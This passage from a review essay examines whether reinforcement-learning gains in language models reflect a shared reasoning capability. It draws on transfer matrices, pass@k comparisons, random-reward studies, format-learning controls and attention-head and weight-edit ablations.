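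A realist can explain the loss by supposing that science training improved the shared capability and also taught skills specific to science questions, which the mathematics training then overwrote. This is probably part of the explanation, because neural networks often lose earlier skills when they train on something new. But it implies that a large part of the gain from science training was not an improvement in the shared capability.

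Science and logic interfered with each other in a different way. Logic training alone gave 88.1% on the logic test. Adding science training reduced this to 83.0% when science came second and 80.5% when it came first. A copy trained on science, then mathematics, then logic got only 63.8% on logic. Mixing the three domains in one run gave 95.4%, so the interference came from the schedule rather than a lack of capacity.

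### Experiments that found more transfer, and less

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) report wider transfer in *Reasoning Gym*. Reasoning Gym is a library of programs that generate and check unlimited new problems of more than 100 types. The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each on a single category of problem, and tested them on other categories. Training on games raised the algebra score from 23.8% to 45.6%. Training on algorithmic problems raised the algebra score to 52.9% and the geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%.

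In the other direction, training on algebra raised the games score only from 8.4% to 9.2%. The difference between this 0.8-point gain and the 21.8-point gain from games to algebra is as lopsided as any in these studies, but it is weak evidence against a shared capability, because the games scores hardly rise after any training. In a companion experiment, even training on games raised the score on a new game only from 0 to 3.3%. Games may be so hard for a model of this size that better reasoning would not show up in its scores.

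The matrix is incomplete, but some pairs of training types were scored on the same two tests. Algorithmic training raised algebra by 29.1 points and geometry by 22.3, while games training raised them by 21.8 and 6.0. The ratio of the algebra gain to the geometry gain is therefore 1.3 after algorithmic training and 3.6 after games training. In log-odds, the ratios are 0.36 and 0.45, which are fairly close. The scale matters this much because geometry began near zero. Logic training and games training both raised "cognition", a category of pattern problems, by about 13 points, but they raised graph problems by 9.1 and 2.7. That mismatch remains in log-odds, though it may be chance if the tests were small.

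Stojanovski and colleagues note that some of the rapid early improvement in training came from learning to format answers properly, which earned the models a small bonus. Formatting may also have affected transfer to two outside benchmarks. Training on Reasoning Gym's mathematical problems raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's score by 9.7 points on MATH and by 0.5 on GSM8K. The GSM8K test showed the model eight worked examples before each question, while the MATH test showed none, so learning to format answers would help more on MATH. The benchmarks also differ in difficulty, so this is only one possible explanation. The same training raised the score of Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by only 1.1 points on MATH.

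Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) found the least transfer, in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They trained Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on more than 50,000 of GURU's mathematics problems, and ran each experiment three times. Scores rose on all the mathematics tests, from grade-school to competition problems. Scores on HumanEval and SuperGPQA, a science test, barely changed at any size. The larger models got worse on Zebra Puzzle, most clearly at 14 billion parameters.

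If a single capability contributed to scores on all the tests, a large and repeated gain in mathematics should have come with gains on the others, unless those had very low loadings on it. But the code test has 164 questions and the science test has 200, so a gain of two or three points on either could have gone unnoticed.

*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) reports a similar but weaker result. Training two small Qwen models on mathematics alone, by several methods, maintained or slightly raised their scores on HumanEval and on BBH, a set of general reasoning tasks.

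These results seem to conflict with GURU's matrix, in which code scores improved readily with training on other domains. One possible reason is that Cheng, Hao and colleagues reported each copy's scores from the point in training when its average across the tests was highest, while Tan and colleagues followed the scores throughout training, including any later decline. None of these experiments used a model with more than 72 billion parameters, so they can't show whether transfer becomes broader in the largest models.

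### What could spread besides reasoning

Some of the clearest transfer comes from an experiment with no mathematics in its training data. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo3, a 7B model, on four kinds of constraint puzzle. The model first imitated worked solutions from a stronger model and then practised by reinforcement learning. They tested it on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and counted a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeded. The share solved rose from 16% to 23% after imitation, then to 29% after ordinary reinforcement learning, or 36% with an added reward for unusual correct solutions.

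To see what had changed, they divided the model's written reasoning into short steps, such as computing, checking and backtracking. On the mathematics problems, the average answer had 2.8 steps before the puzzle training and 19.6 after the imitation stage. Checking steps rose from 0.1 per answer to 4.0. So the model learned from the puzzles to work at greater length and check its work. This habit is a shared cause of the gains on both kinds of task, and many people would call it part of reasoning. But the experiment trained the model only on puzzles, so it can't show whether the gains on the two kinds of task would keep the same proportions under other training.

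Tool use is a less ambiguous example of a rival cause. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) let a 7B model run Python programs while it worked, and trained it only on mathematics. It scored 73.6% on WebInstruct, a set of questions from many subjects. An ordinary Qwen2.5-7B model scored 52.3% with the same tool and 60.4% without it, so it was using the tool badly. Chen and colleagues conclude that the gain came from skill with the tool, which doesn't depend on the subject. The comparison is imperfect because the trained model started from a different version of Qwen2.5. Still, a matrix built from such models could have a consistent pattern of gains in every row because the models had all learned when to write a program.

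### The same training in different models

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks their scores moved in opposite directions. On BoxNet, a Reasoning Gym task, Qwen's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, while Gemma's fell. Besides having different makers, the models differed in that Gemma had already been instruction-tuned.

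Different models could have different loadings, so some disagreement about the size of the gains is unsurprising. It is more serious if a model's mathematics score rises while another score falls, because a single capability can't have caused both changes unless one of the loadings is negative.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain these results without any change in ability. In their mathematical model, the language model first picks a strategy for a problem and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning favours all the strategies that worked on similar training problems and keeps their frequencies relative to one another the same. Suppose that before training, the language model would try direct calculation on a new problem half the time, exhaustive search 30% of the time and working backwards 20% of the time. If training rewards calculation and search equally, and working backwards less,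 then in the limit the language model stops working backwards, calculation rises to 62.5% and search rises to 37.5%. If only search solves the new problem, and the language model always carries out its strategy correctly, its accuracy rises from 30% to 37.5%. If only working backwards solves it, accuracy falls from 20% to zero.

The same training therefore helps some tasks and harms others, depending on what the model tended to do beforehand. This fits the difference between Qwen and Gemma. The derivation assumes a fixed list of strategies and a simplified form of learning, and the authors claim only that its qualitative predictions match the data. They also found that, across 240 questions, the average number of different strategies in Qwen's answers to each question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after.

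The theory also predicts that a model that imitates demonstrations learns only the strategies the demonstrator happened to use, even if others would have worked. In the example, if every demonstration used calculation, the model would abandon search too. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained the models to imitate 40,000 mathematics solutions written by a larger Qwen model, Gemma got worse on all the tasks outside mathematics. Qwen got worse on many but improved on some tests of knowledge and planning, and on a hard version of GPQA it beat the models trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute the difference to Qwen's habits being closer to those of the larger Qwen model.

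In *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared how reinforcement learning and imitation affect different reasoning skills. They wrote separate tests for calculation, enumeration (listing every case), simulation, recall of facts and diagnosis (finding an error in a solution), and gave them to Qwen3 models after training on mathematics. Reinforcement learning kept the five skills fairly balanced. Imitation sharply improved one skill, often diagnosis or calculation, but left others, such as simulation and enumeration, worse than before training. Bai and colleagues conclude that reasoning is a combination of simpler skills and not a single property.

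The imitation result supports them, because one capability can't rise and fall at once. The reinforcement learning result is less clear. A shared capability would produce a roughly balanced profile, but so could training that changed each skill only a little. The diagnosis test also gives credit only when the model explicitly checks its work, so a model could score higher by copying the habit of announcing its checks, without getting better at finding errors.

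## Whether training raises an ability or brings out one already there

Suppose a language model knows how to solve 60% of the problems in one benchmark and 40% of those in another, but it rambles without answering on half of its attempts, so it scores 30% and 20%. Training on logic puzzles then cures the rambling, and its scores double to 60% and 40%. Neither benchmark was part of the training, and the gains have a fixed ratio, as we would expect if the training had raised a single capability. Yet the model still can't solve any problem that it didn't already know how to solve.

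A gain that spreads across tasks can therefore have several causes. Training may have raised a capability that the tasks share, or it may only have taught the model to put its answer where the scoring program reads it, or to write longer solutions. It may also have led the model to use an ability it already had but seldom showed, which researchers call elicitation. The proportional-change test can't separate these explanations, because it checks only whether the scores move together.

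### When a model counts as able to do something

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability if, under some conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tried". The conditions include the wording of the prompt, any worked examples before the question, and the method for choosing each next word. Harding and Sharadin put "tried" in quotation marks because they don't assume that models have intentions. In their sense, a model "tries" to add if adding is the best explanation of its output.

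They suggest checking this by changing the question. If a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. A model that had memorised the answer, or had been instructed to output 57 whatever the question, would also have answered the original question correctly, but it would fail the first check.

On this view, elicitation changes a model's performance but not its capability. If a model fails a benchmark when given only the questions but succeeds when the prompt includes three solved problems, it could already solve such problems. The same is true if it succeeds when the prompt asks for intermediate steps. When training makes a model write longer solutions and its scores rise, the training has merely elicited an ability if some prompt could have produced equally good long solutions before training.

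Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its parameters and architecture, so a fine-tuned model is strictly a new model, and its success doesn't settle what the original could do. But they think that if very little fine-tuning is enough, that is indirect evidence that the original already had the ability. The difference between acquiring an ability and eliciting one is then partly a matter of degree.

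The definition also makes it much easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. One successful prompt can show the ability, but even after a hundred prompts fail, another might work. Someone who says that training only elicited an ability should identify conditions under which the untrained model succeeds, because otherwise no result could count against the claim.

### Success in many attempts

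Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can fail a problem and solve it on the next attempt. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, its pass@1 on that problem is 2%, its pass@64 is 73% and its pass@256 is over 99%. If the model has no chance of solving the problem, pass@k is zero for every k. A large k therefore separates problems that a model rarely solves from problems that it cannot solve.

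Suppose an untrained model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on each attempt. After training, it has a 60% chance on six of them and no chance on the other four. Its average score on one attempt rises from 5% to 36%. But with 100 attempts per problem, the untrained model solves on average over 99% of the problems at least once, while the trained model solves 60%. The untrained model solves more from 18 attempts onward. In this example, training made the model more reliable on some problems and unable to solve the others.

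To estimate pass@k, researchers draw n answers, count the correct ones, and work out how often a random choice of k from the n would include at least one correct answer. If 2 of 128 answers are right, the estimate of pass@64 is 75%.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses these curves to tell whether training brought out an existing ability or added a new one. If pass@1 rises while pass@k at large k stays near or below the untrained model's, training has mainly shifted probability among solutions the model could already produce. If the trained model solves problems the untrained model never solved in the same number of attempts, it has gained a new ability.

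This reading counts a 2% chance of success as an ability, but Harding and Sharadin's would not, because they require reliable success. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds for a model's success rate on a task, one below which success is practically impossible and one above which it is reliable. Training that raises success on a problem from 2% to 60% has elicited an ability by the lower threshold but may have created one by the upper threshold. Factor analyses of leaderboards mostly use scores from single attempts, so a model's η combines which problems it can solve at all with how often it solves them. An intervention can therefore raise η without making any new problem solvable.

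### Reinforcement learning at large k

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better on one attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the untrained models caught up and usually overtook them. In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition-level problems from a collection called Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others and on MATH500, with these results (in percent):

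| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Training more than doubled the model's one-attempt score on MATH500, but the untrained model could already solve nearly every problem there given 256 attempts, so that test could reveal little new ability. On Omni-MATH, which left more room for improvement, the share of solvable problems fell by five points. On the problems used for training, the 256-attempt score also fell, from 67.2% to 64.3%, even though the one-attempt score rose from 9.9% to 42.5%.

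Lucky guesses could inflate the untrained model's results. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to problems that the untrained model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, 24 of 25 such problems had at least one sound solution. On AIME24, after they removed the easily guessed problems, 5 of 6 did, excluding one unclear case. The same pattern appeared in programming, where an answer must pass a set of tests and guessing hardly ever works.

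Their comparison also included a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained to imitate long solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and its pass@k was higher than the original model's at every k. Pass@k can therefore detect new ability when training provides it.

Reinforcement learning may fail to add a new ability because it strengthens solutions that the model has produced and the checker has accepted. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* points out that if a model never solves a problem during training, there is no successful solution to strengthen. The paper's title claims that a curriculum, a planned order of training problems, can overcome this. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would eventually take a model past its starting point.

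### Where training did add something

Cheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with their models trained on all of GURU, and the result depended on the task and the size of the model. On AIME24, the curves of the trained and untrained 7B models crossed at k = 64, as Yue and colleagues would expect, but the trained 32B model stayed ahead of the untrained one at every k tested. On Zebra Puzzle, both trained models solved puzzles that the untrained ones did not solve, even with repeated attempts. The 7B model's curve levelled off at about 32 attempts, while the 32B model's was still rising at the end of the range.

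Zebra Puzzles were part of the GURU training, so this expansion is a gain on a practised task. Mathematics was one of the subjects that improved after training in almost any domain. At 7B, then, gains spread to mathematics, where training seems mostly to have elicited an ability, while the clearest new ability was on Zebra Puzzles, which hardly benefited from other training. This weakens the case for taking broad transfer as a sign that a shared capability has grown. However, the comparison covers only two tasks, and the 32B result on AIME24 doesn't fit it. Some of the gain on Zebra Puzzles could also come from learning to fill in the grid properly.

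Pass@k also depends on the settings for choosing words. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers more alike, so repeated attempts help less. When Cheng and colleagues let the trained model choose less likely words more often, its pass@k at large k improved. But Yue and colleagues had earlier made a trained model's answers as varied as the untrained model's, and it still fell behind at large k. Cheng and colleagues recommend treating pass@k as an informative but incomplete measure of what a model can do.

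### Rewards that carry no information

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning can improve a model even when the rewards are random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that in their experiments random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Rewarding wrong answers also produced some gains. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so nearly three quarters of the gain from correct rewards might not depend on learning any mathematics.

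Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition newer than the model. *Checking the Checkers* describes three competing explanations. Shao and colleagues suggested that the training algorithm, which caps the size of each update, favours what the model already tends to do, in this case reasoning in the style of computer code. Another group argued that this effect is too small to matter and that stronger models benefit because fewer of their randomly rewarded answers are wrong.

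The remaining explanation is contamination, meaning the model had already seen the test problems. When given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that the developers of Qwen2.5-Math acknowledged possible contamination in their report, because the training and validation sets of MATH are so similar. If contamination is the cause, random rewards brought out remembered answers, and Harding and Sharadin would not count recalling those as an ability to solve the problems.

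Contamination is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that random rewards produced gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They used two saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its main pre-training and one from shortly afterwards, when its developers had switched to more task-focused text. They trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the earlier version had written the answers, the later version gained 4.5 points on average over 16 runs and the earlier one gained 0.6. When the later version had written them, it gained 13.7 points and the earlier one gained 2.9. Since the answers and rewards were the same, the gap in gains must come from how the two versions differed before this training.

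Mao and colleagues also report far larger gains for the best runs, including one that took the later version from 13.5% to 80%. These figures are less convincing than the averages, because picking the best of 16 runs requires knowing their scores, which brings back the information about correct answers that random rewards are supposed to exclude.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random strings but kept the instruction to solve the problem, show the reasoning and give the answer on a final line in a set format. In the best of 32 runs, the score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model can't have learned arithmetic from random strings. Mao and colleagues conclude that the instruction prompted useful behaviour the model already had, and that random rewards sometimes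 made that behaviour more usable. The instruction also specifies the answer format, so some of the gain may come from learning that format.

### Mistaking format for ability

A study of counterexamples from October 2026 shows how large the effect of format can be. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, trained Qwen3-4B to disprove false mathematical statements by giving examples that break them. The model first imitated 1,000 demonstrations and then practised by reinforcement learning, with a program checking its examples. Zouak and colleagues also tested it on ordinary mathematics, with the following accuracies (in percent, averaged over four training runs):

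| Test | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 13 | 55 | 65 |
| MMLU college mathematics | 34 | 54 | 72 |
| GSM8K | 83 | 82 | 88 |

The model's score rose from 13% to 65% after training on a different kind of problem, but Zouak and colleagues explain that the untrained model scored so low largely because it did not follow the answer template, which it learned in the imitation stage. They regard GSM8K as the cleaner test of transfer because the untrained model already formatted its answers correctly there. Imitation did not improve the GSM8K score, and reinforcement learning raised it to five points above the untrained model's.

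The untrained model may also have reached its length limit before answering. In a separate test, Zouak and colleagues asked it whether true theorems were true, and on 62% of them it hit the limit before giving a verdict. If the same happened on MATH-500, the training helped partly by getting the model to finish. Longer answers do not generally explain gains from reinforcement learning. When Cheng and colleagues trained models on single domains, answers grew longer in mathematics and science but shorter in code, logic and tables.

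Format learning distorts the ratios that the proportional-change test relies on. From the untrained model to the final one, log-odds rose by 2.5 on MATH-500, 1.6 on MMLU and 0.4 on GSM8K. If we treat the imitation stage as a rough control for format and count only what reinforcement learning added, the gains are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5. The MMLU test has only 100 questions, so chance could easily account for its larger gain. The corrected results are consistent with a single cause that affected all three tests about equally. This mildly supports a shared capability, but all three tests are in mathematics, and the imitation stage surely taught more than format.

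Results from repeated attempts on the counterexample task itself are similar. In one training run, imitation raised the one-attempt score only from 30% to 35%, but raised pass@8, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts, from 49% to 64%. Reinforcement learning then raised the one-attempt score to 50% but pass@8 only to about 68%, so it mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve within eight attempts. Imitation's gain in pass@8 may also partly reflect format, since the share of answers in the required form rose from 45% to 100%.

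Training can also hide an ability. The imitation stage seemed to destroy the model's ability to recognise true theorems, but some of it was probably still there. With the training prompt, the model's score on true theorems fell from 27% to 0% because it tried to refute everything. When Zouak and colleagues asked directly whether each theorem was true or false, it still got 21% right. Reinforcement learning then raised the score with the training prompt to about 65%, although the training included no true theorems. It rewarded the model only when its example made the statement's conclusion false, with no partial credit for meeting the statement's conditions. The model declined to give a counterexample for only 10% of the false statements, so it was not simply refusing more often.

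### Controls that separate the explanations

Researchers can test the explanations by comparing the trained model with suitable alternatives. Each comparison below starts from a performance gap between the trained and untrained models on a task outside the training.

| Control | If training taught only format | If it elicited an existing ability | If it raised an ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put worked examples in the untrained model's prompt | The gap closes | The gap closes or narrows | The gap remains |
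| Train a copy only to answer in the required format | The gap closes | The gap may narrow | The gap remains |
| Give both models many attempts | The untrained model catches up if it sometimes uses the format | The untrained model catches up | The untrained model stays behind |
| Repeat the training on several base models | Gains are largest where formatting was worst | Gains depend on what each model had already learned | Gains appear in most models that can learn the trained task |

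None of these controls is perfect. Worked examples can teach the task as well as the format. Yue and colleagues gave the untrained models no worked examples, to avoid influencing their reasoning, and tested trained and untrained models with the same prompt. This strengthens their large-k result, because the untrained models caught up without examples. But it also means that the trained models' one-attempt gains include an unknown amount of format learning.

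Training on format alone requires a reward that ignores whether the answer is right. For example, the model could be rewarded whenever it finishes within its token limit and puts any answer in the required place. Random rewards are a slightly different control because they may reinforce other habits, such as reasoning in code.

When researchers test a model with repeated attempts, they need to try several sampling settings and read some of the successful solutions. They also need enough attempts, because a model that uses the right format once in a thousand answers will appear unable to solve anything with 64 tries per problem (k = 64).

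Using several base models reduces the risk that a result depends on one model's training history. A study of random rewards that used only Qwen2.5-Math would have suggested that almost any reward improves reasoning, but results from Llama and OLMo2 contradicted this. Testing on problems written after the models' training data was collected also helps, because all four controls can be misleading if a model remembers the answers.

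In a transfer matrix, each test needs its own controls, because a model may follow one test's format but not another's. Researchers can subtract the format-only copy's gain from each cell and apply the proportional-change test to the remainder. Subtracting in log-odds is safer than in percentage points, because a copy that has learned the format may already be close to the ceiling on an easy test.

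## Which tasks fail together when parts of a model are removed

Ablation mostly avoids the problem of format learning, because switching off part of a model teaches it nothing new. If that part serves a shared capability, performance on all the indicator tasks should fall in proportion to their loadings on that capability. If the tasks depend on separate skills, it should be possible to damage one skill and spare the rest.

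### How an ablation works

The experimenter first chooses what to switch off. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers, and each head is large enough to measure on its own. Between the attention steps are neurons, which are much smaller units. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, found that neurons are too small to test individually. Switching one off changed the model's predictions by less than the rounding error of the computation, and the ranking of neurons differed between two halves of the data. Only groups of about 100 gave repeatable results. In 45 of 50 such groups, removing the whole group made the model's predictions worse, even though the separate effects of its neurons added up to an improvement.

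The experimenter then replaces the part's output, usually with zero, but sometimes with its average output over many texts or its output on an unrelated text. To remove a single attention head, the experimenter has to replace its output before the layer mixes it with the outputs of the other heads. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that set a slice of the layer's output to zero after the mixing, which removes part of every head's output instead of one head's entire output. In GPT-2 small, an old model with 144 heads, the effects of this faulty ablation had almost no correlation with those of the correct one (0.057). The five heads that mattered most under each method had no heads in common.

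Finally, the experimenter compares scores before and after, both on the task of interest and on control tasks that the part should not affect. The measure must be able to register any damage from the ablation. GPT-2 small got 0% on simple sums, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. It got 99.5% on a copying task, where an ablation could make the model much less confident without changing any of its answers. Huang therefore measured the logarithm of the probability the model gave the right answer, which can fall even when accuracy doesn't.

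For models that write out their reasoning, results also depend on which words the experimenter scores. Mishra ranked heads by how much removing them lowered the probability of the final answer when the model was given its own written reasoning. This ranking was nearly useless, because the reasoning usually stated the answer and the model only had to copy it. When Mishra used it to choose which 40 of a small model's 336 heads to remove, accuracy on GSM8K was 27.6 points lower than when the ranking was based on the reasoning itself.

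### The heads that mathematics depends on

Testing heads one at a time is slow. To find the five most important heads in Llama-3.1-8B by removing the worst one, then the next worst, and so on, an experimenter has to test the model about 5,000 times. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, needed only 100 tests. In each, they switched off a different random 2% of the heads, about 20, and measured accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems. Each head was off in about two of the tests. They then fitted the equation

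accuracy = b + (the sum of x_j over the heads that were off) + noise

where b is the intact model's accuracy and x_j is the effect of removing head j. With 1,024 unknown effects and 100 measurements, countless solutions fit perfectly. Bair and colleagues used a method called the Lasso, which adds a penalty for the total size of the effects and so sets most of them to exactly zero. They kept the five heads with the most negative effects.

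The method assumes that only a few heads matter much for a task and that their effects roughly add up. Both assumptions seem good enough here. In one comparison, removing the five heads it chose cut accuracy on the full GSM8K test by 48.4 points, compared with 55.4 for the slow search. Which heads it chooses is less reliable. Bair and colleagues compared its list with a ranking from testing every head once, and on average only a third of the top five heads were the same. Head 13 in layer 15 and head 21 in layer 16 account for most of the drop in accuracy, and the rest of the list is largely noise.

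To see whether the heads served mathematics in general, Bair and colleagues repeated the search on Arithmetic, a set of plain sums, and tested each group of heads on both benchmarks. The intact model scored 78.5% on GSM8K and 85.3% on Arithmetic. The general score is an average over four benchmarks of sentence completion, reading, science questions and MMLU. The drops, in percentage points with their standard deviations across repeated runs, were:

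| Where the search found the heads | Drop on GSM8K | Drop on Arithmetic | Drop in general score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 40.6 ± 6.8 | 60.2 ± 4.3 | 1.0 ± 0.8 |
| Arithmetic | 37.2 ± 3.2 | 67.2 ± 4.6 | 0.2 ± 0.1 |

Bair and colleagues report enough figures to apply the proportional-change test, though they did not apply it. If both groups of heads serve one mathematical capability, the GSM8K drop divided by the Arithmetic drop should be the same in both rows. It is 0.67 in the first row and 0.55 in the second. If the errors are independent, the difference of 0.12 has a standard error of about 0.14, so the two ratios are compatible. Measuring the drops in log-odds gives ratios of 0.63 and 0.50 and the same conclusion.

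The test was not hard to pass. With errors this large, the ratios could have differed by 0.25 without contradicting a shared capability. The two rows are also not independent, because both groups include the two heads whose removal causes most of the damage. Removing nearly the same parts twice should give nearly the same ratio, whatever those parts do.

A study of arithmetic in the same model, cited by Bair and colleagues, found that one of the two heads reads the first number in a sum and the other reads the second. GSM8K's word problems also contain sums, so a model that can't read the numbers will fail both benchmarks. The two benchmarks therefore seem to share a real ability that depends on these heads, but it is closer to reading the numbers in a calculation than to mathematical reasoning.

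The smallest model tested, Llama-3.2-1B, gave a different result. Removing the heads found on GSM8K cut its GSM8K score from 32.9% to 10.1% but its Arithmetic score only from 51.7% to 49.7%. The searches on the two benchmarks found no heads in common. So this model, at least, also relies on parts for GSM8K that it does not need for plain sums. Those parts could be for planning several steps, or just for writing a full solution, which Arithmetic does not require.

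The control tasks help show whether the mathematics heads also serve "reasoning" in the broad sense. One common factor tends to explain much of the variation in scores across leaderboard benchmarks. If the heads served that factor, a fall of 40 points on GSM8K should have come with large falls elsewhere. In Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU fell by 0.5 points and the science benchmark, ARC Challenge, by 1.5. Across the six models that Bair and colleagues tested, from 1 to 14 billion parameters, the GSM8K score fell by 23 to 60 points and the general score by no more than 1.3. Someone who believes in a general reasoning ability has to reply that these heads served only mathematics, which is reasonable, but then removing them provides no evidence for the general ability.

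### Heads that damage many tasks

Some of this separation comes from how Bair and colleagues chose the heads. Their search sometimes picked out heads whose removal harmed almost everything, and they took these off the lists and studied them separately as "universal" heads. In Llama-3.1-8B there were three, all in the first two layers (numbered from 0). Each row below shows the change in points after removing one of them:

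| Head removed | Mathematics | Code | Swearing and rhyming | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, head 31 | −5.8 | −47.0 | −6.7 | −13.2 |
| Layer 1, head 29 | −81.3 | −63.4 | +0.3 | −37.9 |
| Layer 1, head 31 | −81.2 | −40.9 | −8.0 | −25.8 |

These look like the best candidates for parts that serve a general capability, but the ratio of the mathematics loss to the code loss varies widely. Mathematics fell about an eighth as far as code in the first row, 1.3 times as far in the second and twice as far in the third. The second ratio means little, because that ablation reduced nearly all the mathematics and code scores to zero, so the drops only reflect how high the scores were before.

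The results for the other two heads are more informative. Removing head 31 in layer 0 cut the score on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, by 25.6 points and the score on Arithmetic by 2.6. Removing head 31 in layer 1 cut MBPP by 13.6 points and Arithmetic by 85.3, to zero. Because the first ablation did more harm to MBPP and the second did far more harm to Arithmetic, the two heads can't both be acting through a single capability. This pattern, in which each ablation mainly harms a different task, resembles what neuropsychologists call a double dissociation.

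The models' output suggests that the universal heads do something more basic than reasoning. Without head 29 in layer 1, Llama-3.1-8B often repeated one sentence of its working on GSM8K. On MBPP it answered every question with the same function, which checks whether a number is prime. On the multiple-choice benchmarks it gave every option an extremely low probability. Tasks can therefore fail together because the model has stopped writing coherent answers. The swearing score, which counts swear words, hardly changed, perhaps because repetitive text can still contain them.

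Bair and colleagues found another kind of shared failure in the two smallest Llama models. Removing one head from Llama-3.2-3B reduced its MMLU score from 60.4% to 23.7%, about the level of guessing. Its scores on three tests of hazardous knowledge, in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, also fell to about that level. But GSM8K fell by only 1.3 points, and ARC Challenge, which also asks about science, rose by 0.4. Without these two results, the head might have seemed to store knowledge. Bair and colleagues suggest that it instead serves the question format, which is very similar in MMLU and the hazardous-knowledge tests. ARC Challenge may have been unaffected because its usual scoring compares the texts of the possible answers, while MMLU and the hazardous-knowledge tests ask for a letter. They found no such head in the 8B model.

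This is the clearest example of the shared-format explanation, and someone who ran a factor analysis on the four tests might well mislabel their common factor "knowledge".

Mishra looked directly for parts that serve reasoning, in four models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Mishra scored how specific each part was to reasoning by subtracting its importance for comparable text without reasoning from its importance for the model's written reasoning. The ranking of heads by this score differed from the ranking by overall importance, but no more than it changed when Mishra recomputed it on other data. Removing the neurons that seemed most specific to reasoning also damaged reasoning less than removing the most important neurons overall. The test covered one family of models and one benchmark, GSM8K. A realist could take the lack of clear reasoning-specific parts as support for their view, since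 a truly general ability should depend on parts that matter for everything, but heads that keep the text coherent would also matter for everything.

### Removing 24 abilities one at a time

Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, object to looking for single parts, because one head may contribute to several abilities and one ability may be spread over many layers. They instead removed each ability by training an edit to the model's weights that lowered the probability of right answers relative to wrong ones. The training penalised large edits and any effect on the processing of ordinary text. The edits were also "low-rank", meaning that each could change a layer's computations in only two directions.

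They did this for 24 tasks in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. After each removal they also tested the model on about 50 new questions from every one of the 24 tasks. Its average accuracy on those had been 0.497 before any edit. Here are six of the results:

| Ability removed | Score on that ability before | Score after | Average over 24 tasks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical computation | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.516 |
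| Logical reasoning | 93.9% | 51.5% | 0.460 |
| Moral reasoning | 94.4% | 19.4% | 0.480 |
| Common sense | 94.9% | 56.4% | 0.379 |
| Dialogue | 82.5% | 0.0% | 0.413 |
| Spatial reasoning | 72.5% | 75.0% | 0.519 |

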